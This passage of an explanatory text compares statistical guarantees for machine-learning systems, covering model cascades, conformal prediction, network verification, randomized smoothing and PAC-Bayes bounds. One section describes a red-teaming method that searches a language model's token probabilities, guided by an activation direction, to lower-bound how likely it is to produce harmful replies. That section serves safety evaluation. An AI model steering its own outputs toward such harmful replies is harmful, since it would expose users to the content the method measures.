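If positive rows, those that the expensive model would return, are rare, a uniform sample contains few of them. SUPG therefore samples rows with probability proportional to the square root of the cheap model's score. A row that scores 0.64 is eight times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.01, so it gets an eighth of the weight in the estimate. SUPG also samples some rows uniformly so that it doesn't miss positive rows with very low scores.

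To set the threshold, SUPG relies on the central limit theorem, so its guarantee holds only approximately for any finite sample. Liskowski (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, gives the lower limit on precision as

μ − σ × √(2 ln(1/δ)) ÷ √s

where s is the number of sampled rows above the threshold, μ is the share of them that are positive, and σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). If every sampled row above a threshold is positive, σ is zero and the safety margin disappears, as the usual error bars do for a perfect score on a small benchmark.

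*Semantic Operators* (2024) describes LOTUS, a system that lets users filter, join, rank and summarize tables with instructions in plain language. For each operation, a "gold algorithm" defines the correct result. The gold algorithm runs a strong model on every row for a filter and on every pair of rows for a join, which takes a million calls for two tables of 1,000 rows each. LOTUS may substitute a plan that needs less computation if, with probability 1 − δ, the plan meets an accuracy target measured against the gold algorithm's results. In a fact-checking test with targets of 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the substitute plan ran 1.7 times as fast as the full program and kept 99.8% of its accuracy.

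For filters, LOTUS uses SUPG's sampling and normal approximation, so its guarantee is also approximate. Its main addition is a second threshold. Rows scoring above the upper threshold pass, rows scoring below the lower one fail, and the expensive model classifies the rest. LOTUS sets the upper threshold to control precision and the lower one to control recall, using half of the failure probability δ for each.

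### BARGAIN

Zeighami and colleagues tested SUPG on eight datasets with a target of 90% and δ = 10%. It met all of its targets except recall on OntoNotes, a text collection in which 2% of rows are positive. SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs on data they had deliberately altered. They took a table of 50,000 ImageNet rows with roughly 50 positives and relabelled 100 more rows as positive, for example the 100 with the lowest scores, so that most of the positives were where SUPG rarely samples. Few real tables are this misleading, but a user can't rule it out in advance, and a true guarantee has to cover such cases.

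BARGAIN's guarantees hold at any sample size. By default, it considers 20 candidate thresholds, starting with the strictest. At each threshold, it samples uniformly from the rows above it until a test confirms that those rows meet the target, then moves to the next. It stops at the first threshold it can't confirm. Because it tests the thresholds in a fixed order, it doesn't have to divide the allowed failure probability, δ, among them.

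The test is a bet, like the one for monitoring a program in use, but it makes money when the models agree. For a target of 90%, a simple version starts with one pound, gains 10% after each agreement and loses 90% after each disagreement. It confirms the threshold if the total reaches ten pounds. If the true rate of agreement is 90% or lower, the chance of ever reaching ten pounds is at most one in ten. With no disagreements, this takes 25 labels, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 116. In BARGAIN's actual test, the stakes depend on the results so far.

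The table gives the share of expensive calls that each method avoided at a 90% accuracy target. Experiments on the first four datasets used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and those on the others used older networks.

| Dataset | Positive rows | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 24.4% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
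| Screenplays | 22% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 4.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| OntoNotes | 2% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Tacred | 2% | 80.1% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Street video | 29% | 7.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% |

The savings near 100% are less impressive than they look, because when 2% of rows are positive, always answering "no" already agrees with the expensive model on 98% of rows, well above the target. On the four language-model tasks, BARGAIN with a separate threshold for each answer avoided 37% of expensive calls on average. Subtracting the cost of running the cheap model on every row leaves a saving of about 30%. SUPG avoided only 8%, but Zeighami and colleagues had to adapt it because it was not designed for accuracy targets.

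The practical version of BARGAIN guarantees recall only within the range of high scores where at least 2% of rows are positive, and it may miss any positive row outside that range. Zeighami and colleagues prove that if a method samples high-scoring rows more often and guarantees recall on every possible table, its precision must be low when positives are rare. On ImageNet, their strict version reached a precision of 0.1%, no better than returning the whole table, while the practical version reached 97.8%.

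### Streaming cascades

SUPG, LOTUS and BARGAIN all run the cheap model on the entire table before they sample, which in a commercial database can mean millions of calls before the user gets any results. Liskowski presents SUPG-IT, a version of SUPG for the data company Snowflake that processes the table in batches of 4,096 rows. It samples a tenth of each batch without replacement, using SUPG's square-root rule, and sends those rows to the expensive model. It adds the new labels to those from earlier batches, then updates one threshold for precision and another for recall. On a join with 250,000 candidate pairs, it returns the first results after processing about a sixtieth of the data.

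SUPG-IT's bounds rest on the same normal approximation as SUPG's, so they don't hold exactly at finite sample sizes. The algorithm weakens them further by capping the safety margin it adds to the recall target and by relaxing both targets when the two thresholds conflict. Liskowski nevertheless reports that the targets held in tests at δ = 20%. Streaming also loses part of the advantage of a fixed table, because if the rows are in date order, most of the labels used to set the current threshold come from older rows, which may not represent the newest ones well.

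Liskowski's other method, GAMCAL, has no guarantee. It learns a curve that converts the cheap model's scores into probabilities, and the user sets a single number to trade quality against cost. The tests measured quality with F1, which combines precision and recall. To reach an F1 of 0.95, GAMCAL needed the expensive model for 40% of rows on average across six datasets, compared with 51% for SUPG-IT and 52% for a streaming version of LOTUS's cascade. But these figures use the cheapest setting, picked after the results were known, and a user with a new table wouldn't know which setting to choose.

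### Possible and realized savings

A cascade may avoid few calls to the expensive model for two reasons. The cheap model's scores may be too poor to separate safe answers from doubtful ones, or the method for setting thresholds may be too cautious. Hou and colleagues measured these two effects separately. They ran the expensive model on every document, which no real user would do, and found the largest share of calls that any choice of thresholds could have avoided while keeping 95% agreement. They call this share cascadeability, and they call the difference between it and the share actually avoided the realization gap.

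They compared four systems on ten tasks. ScaleDoc trains a small network for each query, and Task Cascade uses a language-model agent to devise easier preliminary questions. These results are for the Qwen models, with a 95% accuracy target, δ = 5%, and labels for a tenth of each table:

| System | Expensive calls avoided | Average agreement | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
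| BARGAIN | 49% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| ScaleDoc | 51% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| Task Cascade | 79% | 95.5% | 8 of 10 |

(Task Cascade ran once per task and the others 100 times.)

The cascadeability of LOTUS and BARGAIN differed by at most two percentage points on every task, but LOTUS always avoided more calls, by at least ten points. On the contracts it avoided 82% and BARGAIN only 11%. Part of this gap comes from the study's changes to both systems. Hou and colleagues gave LOTUS an accuracy target, which it normally lacks, and made BARGAIN use symmetric thresholds, so that accepting "yes" at a score of 0.9 meant accepting "no" at 0.1. BARGAIN also requires 95% agreement among the rows that the cheap model answers, and does not count the other rows, which agree automatically. If the cheap model answers half of the rows, this amounts to 97.5% agreement overall.

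LOTUS's approximation failed on the contracts, where it had the least data, missing the target in 13 of 100 runs when δ allowed about five. A tenth of that table is only 49 contracts. Even if the models agreed on all 49, an exact test could not support letting the cheap model answer everything, because that would take 54 contracts. BARGAIN met the target on the contracts in all 100 runs.

One experiment kept ScaleDoc's scores but changed the method for setting the threshold. With its own method, ScaleDoc met its target in 85.0% of runs and avoided 51% of calls. With BARGAIN's test, it met the target in 98.9% of runs but avoided only 21% of calls. With LOTUS's method, it met the target in 95.6% of runs and avoided 52% of calls. The normal approximation is therefore often good enough in practice, and it avoids many more calls than BARGAIN's test, but a user can't tell in advance which tables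 will be the exceptions.

The money a cascade saves isn't proportional to the number of large-model calls it avoids. Input to the small Qwen model costs 28% as much as input to the large one, so a cascade on long documents has to avoid about 28% of large-model calls to break even. On a set of film scripts, LOTUS avoided 17% and BARGAIN avoided 5%, so neither broke even. Task Cascade avoided many calls, but building its stages made it between 2.9 and 12.3 times as expensive as running the large model on every document.

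The possible savings are also smaller when the expensive model is less confident. In tests on Wikipedia discussions and game reviews, cascadeability was above 95% for the documents on which the expensive model was most confident and below 35% for those on which it was least confident.

An accuracy target, like an implication guarantee, can hide errors on rare rows. In a collection of company emails, the large Qwen model judged that senior employees had sent about 10% of the messages. A cascade could miss half of those messages and still agree with the model on 95% of the collection.

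### Skipping a model's long reasoning

PAC reasoning, a method from 2025, applies the same idea to a model that can either answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning. The quick answer takes the place of the cheap model and the long reasoning takes the place of the expensive one. The method computes an uncertainty score for each quick answer and triggers the long reasoning only when the score is above a threshold. Its guarantee is

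Pr over the calibration sample [ average loss relative to full reasoning ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

If the loss is 1 when the quick answer differs from the reasoned one and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the rate of disagreement. The guarantee then has the same limitation as the others, because the reasoned answer may be wrong. It also depends on new questions resembling the calibration sample when the model sets its threshold once and then answers them, unlike the guarantee for a query over a fixed table.

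## How the bound compares with conformal prediction and network verification

Several other methods limit the errors of a neural network, and many of their guarantees use the same 95% figure as Bastani's. The meaning of that figure depends on what is random, what stays fixed and which inputs the guarantee covers. In Bastani's guarantee, the labelled sample (δ) and the new input (ε) are random, and the network stays fixed. The guarantee covers the inputs in use taken together, not any particular one.

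### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets one threshold from labelled data, much as Bastani's algorithm does. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure for an image classifier. With a 90% target, it has four steps:

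1. Take n labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Give each image a score, which is one minus the classifier's confidence in the true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

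With 100 images, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, so nine scores lie above it. By the same ranking argument that gave the average miss rate of Bastani's threshold, the set contains a new image's true label with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. Conformal researchers call this probability the coverage. (In work on abstention, the same word means the share of inputs that get an answer.)

The argument requires only that the 100 images and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This condition is weaker than i.i.d. sampling. Rows drawn at random from a table without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

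The 90.1% is an average over both new images and possible samples of 100 labelled images. But a team usually draws only one sample, which fixes its threshold and its actual coverage, although nobody knows the value of that coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates report that across samples the actual coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down. For n = 100, this is Beta(91, 10).

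The coverage falls below 90% when the sample contains too few difficult images, meaning those with scores in the top 10% of the whole distribution. The threshold is the tenth largest score in the sample, so it is too low if at most nine of the 100 images are difficult. By the binomial formula, this has a 45% probability, so nearly half of the teams that follow the procedure correctly get sets that miss the right label more than 10% of the time. About one team in 18 gets coverage below 85%.

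More data makes the shortfall smaller but not much less likely. With 1,000 images, coverage is still below 90% in about 48% of samples, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that it is typically between 88% and 92%.

Whether this matters depends on how often someone repeats the calibration. A company that sets a new threshold for each of thousands of customers can expect good and bad calibration samples to balance out, so a guarantee on the average failure rate is enough to control its total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates one program and uses it for years has only one calibration sample, and needs some assurance that it wasn't a bad one.

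### Adding a confidence level

Vladimir Vovk gave a PAC version of the guarantee in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The procedure is the same except for the threshold, which is set so that k scores lie above it. The value of k comes from the same binomial calculation as in Bastani's algorithm, so coverage falls below 1 − ε with probability at most δ.

The table compares the two versions for a target of 90%, with δ = 0.05 in the PAC version:

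| Labelled images | Version | Scores above the threshold | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Split conformal | 9 | 45% | 90.1% |
| 100 | PAC | 4 | 2.4% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | Split conformal | 99 | 48% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | PAC | 84 | 4.9% | 91.5% |

The confidence level makes the prediction sets larger. With 100 images, a user who asks for 90% coverage gets 95% on average, so the sets include extra labels that a 90% target doesn't require. The difference shrinks to 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 images. The PAC version also needs at least 29 images at these settings. A simpler method in Vovk's paper, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs well over 150.

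*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) warns engineers not to use the PAC version to certify that a system is safe. Suppose a tester records 59 runs of a robot, scores each safe run 0 and each unsafe run 1, and sets k to zero. The prediction set for the next run is "safe" if every recorded run was safe, and "safe or unsafe" otherwise. The second set is always correct but uninformative, because it includes every possible outcome.

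Now suppose the robot is unsafe on 10% of runs. In 99.8% of samples, the set is "safe or unsafe", which has at least 95% coverage only because it includes both outcomes. In the other 0.2%, the set is "safe", which is wrong on 10% of new runs. High confidence in the set's coverage therefore doesn't show that the robot is safe.

Coppola and Mazo conclude that this kind of conformal prediction can't provide a valid interval for a failure rate, and that testers should use methods such as Clopper-Pearson. The warning is useful, but the conclusion seems too strong. If the tester fixes ε and k in advance and counts "safe or unsafe" as a failed test, the procedure is identical to the exact binomial test. That test also avoids false claims about bad programs by rejecting them. Choosing the levels after looking at the calibration results is a more serious mistake, which Coppola and Mazo found in one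 earlier paper.

### Conformal risk control

A prediction set either contains the right label or doesn't, but many errors are a matter of degree. If a photograph shows four people and the detector finds three, it makes sense to count a loss of 0.25. Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction to losses between 0 and 1. It picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on the labelled sample is at most

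ε − (1 − ε) ÷ n

For ε = 10%, the limit is 9.91% with 1,000 examples and 9.1% with 100. The expected loss on a new case is then at most ε, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the limit of 9.1% allows nine errors in 100, the same number as in split conformal prediction.

Like split conformal prediction, the method has no δ, so the average loss can exceed ε if the sample is unlucky. The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A detector with an average loss of 10% might miss a tenth of the people in every photograph, or everyone in a tenth of the photographs. Learn then Test adds a confidence level and also handles losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious.

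### Guarantees for one input

A patient cares whether a prediction is reliable for people like them, rather than on average over all patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else.

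No method can achieve the stronger guarantee of 95% coverage for every possible patient, for all distributions, without giving useless answers. Suppose a method uses the records of 1,000 patients to predict that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 units. If the records contain exact measurements, none of the 1,000 matches the new patient exactly. Now suppose that blood pressure falls by 40 in patients within a tiny range around this one, and everything else stays the same. If the range is narrow enough, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include nobody from it. The method then receives the same data as before and gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

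The fall was 40, but it could have been any number. To guarantee 95% coverage for this patient whatever the fall is, the method's range must include each possible number at least 95% of the time, which makes its expected length infinite.

The argument doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as a form with three tick boxes, because a large sample will contain many copies of each combination of ticks. Researchers can also avoid the argument by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

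An average guarantee also limits how many inputs can have low coverage, as Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If the average coverage is 95%, at least 90% of inputs must have coverage of 50% or more, and at least 80% must have coverage of 75% or more, because otherwise the average would be lower. These bounds follow from Markov's inequality and hold for every distribution, but they don't identify which inputs have low coverage.

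Colombo also uses Cantelli's inequality, which accounts for how much the coverage varies between inputs. If nobody has measured this variation, Cantelli's inequality is no better than Markov's, and in the first example it gives 30% where Markov's gives 50%. For one method on CIFAR-10, Colombo estimates a variance of 0.007, which would raise the figure to about 70%. The 70% is an estimate, because a formal bound also needs a limit on the error in the variance. Each local estimate uses only a few similar images, so some of the measured variation is probably noise.

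### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to meet it is to limit the overall failure rate to 0.5%, because even if all the failures fall in a single group of that size, the group's failure rate is at most 5%. At δ = 0.05, testing for 0.5% takes 598 cases without a failure, compared with 59 for 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that meets the requirement can give ranges with a much shorter expected length. The requirement is so demanding because it covers every possible group, including one assembled afterwards from the patients with the worst predictions.

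The task becomes much easier if the user lists the groups in advance, because the user can then calibrate each group separately and give it its own threshold. If ten groups must all meet their limits with 95% confidence, the PAC version needs at least 104 labelled examples per group at ε = δ = 0.05, the same number it needs per hole in a sketch with ten holes. Grouping the sample by the true label gives a conformal counterpart of Bastani's conditional guarantee.

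A better score can also spread the errors more evenly. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score in the procedure above gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets miss the true label too often in hard groups and too rarely in easy ones. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, whose score adds up the classifier's confidence in every label from the most likely down to the true one. This tends to even out the errors but doesn't guarantee coverage for any group.

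The same choice between individual and group guarantees arises when a router decides whether a fast model or an expensive one should answer a question. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) shows that a router that must be safe for each question separately has to call the expensive model with probability at least 1 − ε on almost every question where the fast model's answer is too far from the expensive model's. Zeng and Jing conclude that this allows no savings, but their theorem restricts only the questions on which the fast model falls short. A router that identified those questions perfectly could still save money on the others. Real routers have only an imperfect uncertainty score, so they would have to use the expensive model almost every time.

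Zeng and Jing's practical alternative covers groups that the user lists in advance. Their router sets a threshold for each group and applies the strictest when a question belongs to several. With a single confidence level, every group above a minimum size then meets the limit. But the proof leaves two constants unspecified, so it doesn't establish how many labelled questions a given router needs.

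Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, applied group thresholds to PAC reasoning, which skips the long reasoning when a quick answer seems reliable enough. They compared a single threshold with a separate one for each group, such as each subject in a set of mathematics problems. These results are for two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters each:

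| Benchmark and limit on disagreement | Group errors above the limit, single threshold | Group errors above the limit, group thresholds | Tokens saved, single threshold | Tokens saved, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 5% | 1.0 points | 0 | 57% | 43% |
| ZebraLogic, 8% | 10.3 points | 0 | 28% | 11% |
| GPQA, 15% | 0.3 points | 0 | 9% | 14% |

With a single threshold, the average disagreement was within the limit on all three benchmarks, but some groups exceeded it. On ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, the group with the largest puzzles had high disagreement. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed the excess but usually made the savings much smaller, because each threshold was based on fewer examples.

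These guarantees are weaker than they appear from the zeros in the table. Like other cascade guarantees, they limit only disagreement with the slower model. Each group's limit has its own 95% confidence, so with ten groups the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 50%. Huang and colleagues used a normal approximation instead of an exact bound, and they report averages over 100 repetitions, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even where the average did not.

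When there are no predefined groups, the method sorts questions into three clusters by uncertainty. A guarantee for questions of medium uncertainty is probably less useful to a biologist than one for biology questions.

### Formal verification of a network

In formal verification, the user describes a region of inputs and a property, and a program called a verifier tries to prove, without needing a sample, that the network has that property at every point in the region. Nobody can define the region of all photographs that show a person, so a typical region is the set of all slightly altered versions of one labelled photograph, such as those in which the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 10%.

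A toy detector with two pixels shows how such a proof works. Call the pixels' brightness a and b, and suppose that each is 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1. The detector accepts the image if its score is at least 0.2:

score = (a + b − 0.5) − max(0, a − b)

The verifier can start by finding the range of each part of the score. The first bracket lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the maximum lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.1, which isn't enough to prove that the detector always accepts. This bound is too cautious because it combines two extremes that can't occur together. The bracket is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, and the maximum is highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.4.

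The verifier can get an exact answer by considering two cases. If a is at least b, the score simplifies to 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If a is less than b, the maximum is zero and the score is a + b − 0.5, which is also at least 0.3. The detector therefore accepts every image in the region.

Many networks contain thousands of units of the form max(0, …), and each may need a split like this. Twenty splits give over a million cases. Practical verifiers use tighter estimates to avoid most of the splits, but large networks remain hard to verify.

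A successful proof holds with certainty, so it has no δ, and it doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs. No change of this size can make the toy detector reject the image. But the proof doesn't limit how often the detector misreads real photographs, because it covers only the region around one of them. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since a detector that gives every image a score of zero is stable under small changes but misses every person.

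According to Nazeri and colleagues, verification has made significant progress for feedforward and convolutional networks, which often classify images. For transformers, the networks behind language models, they describe research on resistance to small changes in the input. They say that existing methods don't readily extend to verifying a large language model's behaviour, because it has so many possible inputs and outputs, it generates text at random and its harmful replies may be very rare. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible 128-token replies, too many for a verifier to check one by one.

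### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also gives a guarantee for all small changes to one image, but it uses a binomial test instead of a full proof about the network. The tester adds random noise to many copies of the image and runs the classifier on each. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

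radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the label that most of them receive can't change.

The tester doesn't know p exactly, so they use a Clopper-Pearson lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "person", p is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.62. The radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image can alter each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

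Only the noise is random, and the tester generates it, so the i.i.d. condition holds by construction. Because the image and the classifier are fixed, the guarantee, like a formal proof, doesn't limit how many real photographs the classifier gets wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to process many noisy copies of every image.

### Lower bounds on harmful replies

Sampling is a poor way to show that a language model *can* produce a harmful reply to a given prompt. If no sampled reply is harmful, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is zero, because a model that never gives a harmful reply would produce the same result. If one reply in ten million were harmful, a tester would need to sample about 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

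Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which multiply to give the probability of a whole reply. If the tester finds several different harmful replies, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the total probability of harm. The bound is exact and has no δ, because any harmful replies the tester hasn't found can only add to the total.

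The search also doesn't have to complete each reply, because Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful partial reply stays harmful whatever follows. If the first three tokens are already harmful and have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, the method adds their product, 0.0001, to its total, which covers every possible continuation.

There are too many possible replies to examine them all, so the method searches where it is more likely to find harmful ones. It computes the average difference between the model's internal activity on 64 harmful replies and on 64 harmless ones. It then explores partial replies that are fairly likely and whose activity points in the harmful direction. If this difference is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower, but still valid.

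Nazeri and colleagues gave each method a budget of about 1,000 tokens. These results are for three different prompts, with the model choosing among its ten most likely tokens at each step and a temperature (which controls the randomness of the choice) of 1:

| Model | Harmful replies found by plain sampling | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | None | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
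| Llama 3.2 3B, first prompt | None | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second prompt | None | 0 to 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An upper limit of 26.4% corresponds to only 12 sampled replies, so the interval is wide. The new lower bounds are positive but far below the upper limits. For the first Llama prompt, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 20.

A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a model breaks a requirement, but not that it meets one. If the requirement for the first Llama prompt were at most one harmful reply in ten million, 1,000 tokens of search would be enough to show that the model fails. If harmful replies occurred at the lower-bound rate, a tester would have to sample about 7 million replies for a 95% chance of finding one. To show that the model meets the requirement, the tester would still need an upper bound from sampling.

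The result also depends on the definition of harm. For these three prompts, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, even if the model surrounded the term with warnings. Each bound covers only one prompt, so it doesn't limit how often the model gives harmful replies to the prompts that users write.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data itself, so the user doesn't have to set any labels aside. Before training, the user chooses a probability distribution P over networks. Training then produces another distribution, Q, and the program draws its network at random from Q. If the networks in Q make no errors on the n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ their average failure rate R satisfies

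ln(1/(1 − R)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] ÷ n

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution from P. If Q puts all its weight on one program, KL(Q‖P) is the logarithm of one over the weight P gave that program, and the resulting bound is almost the same as the one that gives likely programs a larger share of δ.

With 50,000 training cases, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5,000, the limit on R is 9.5%. Testing one finished network on 50,000 separate cases without an error would give a limit of 0.006%. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when a team can't spare labels for a test, or wants to understand why a trained network does well on new data. They also apply only to the average over the networks in Q, so the network a program draws may be worse.

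### Combining a proof with a test

A verifier can be used to check each case in a binomial test. Suppose a team wants the person detector to work even if someone slightly changes the pixels of an image. The team draws 59 random images of people and uses the verifier to try to prove that the detector still detects the person in each image under every allowed change. If all 59 proofs succeed, the team can claim with 95% confidence that for at least 95% of new images of people, no allowed change causes a miss.

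This claim needs both methods, because the proofs cover every small change to only 59 images, while an ordinary test covers new images but not deliberate changes to them. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, the team has to count that image as a failure, so a slow verifier makes the test harder to pass but never makes the claim false. An attacker who can choose both the photograph and the changes could still pick one of the remaining 5%.

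*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of guarantee for conformal prediction. It proves a lower limit on coverage when an attacker may change each input by a bounded amount, and accounts for the limited size of the calibration sample. The system also uses rules that connect different predictions. For example, a rule could require anything labelled as a stop sign to have eight sides. The system raised certified coverage by up to 12% on a set of traffic signs.

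The exact part of a combined guarantee can also be a rule of arithmetic. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compute conformal sets for the digits in an image and for their sum, then remove every value that is inconsistent with the addition rule. Suppose the digit sets are {3, 8} and {4}, which allow only 7 or 12, and the set for the sum is {11, 12}. The sum must then be 12 and the digits 8 and 4. If the digit sets together miss a true digit at most 2.5% of the time and the set for the sum misses the true sum at most 2.5% of the time, the remaining sets contain all the true values at least 95% of the time. The addition rule adds no error because it holds for every pair of digits, but an incomplete or wrong rule can lower the coverage.

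### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | What is random | What stays fixed | Which inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test | Test sample (δ) and new input (ε) | The whole program | New inputs from the same distribution, taken together |
| Bastani's threshold and PAC conformal prediction | Labelled sample (δ) and new input (ε) | The network and its scores | New inputs from the same distribution, taken together |
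| Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control | Labelled sample and new input, in one average | The network and its scores | New inputs from the same distribution, taken together |
| Group thresholds | Labelled sample and new input within a group | The network and the list of groups | Each listed group, taken as a whole |
| Formal verification | Nothing | The network and the region | Every input in the region |
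| Randomized smoothing | Noise that the tester adds | The classifier and one image | Every image within the radius |
| Lower bound from token probabilities | The model's reply | The model, its settings and one prompt | One prompt |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Training sample, new input and choice of network | The distribution P | New inputs from the same distribution, taken together |
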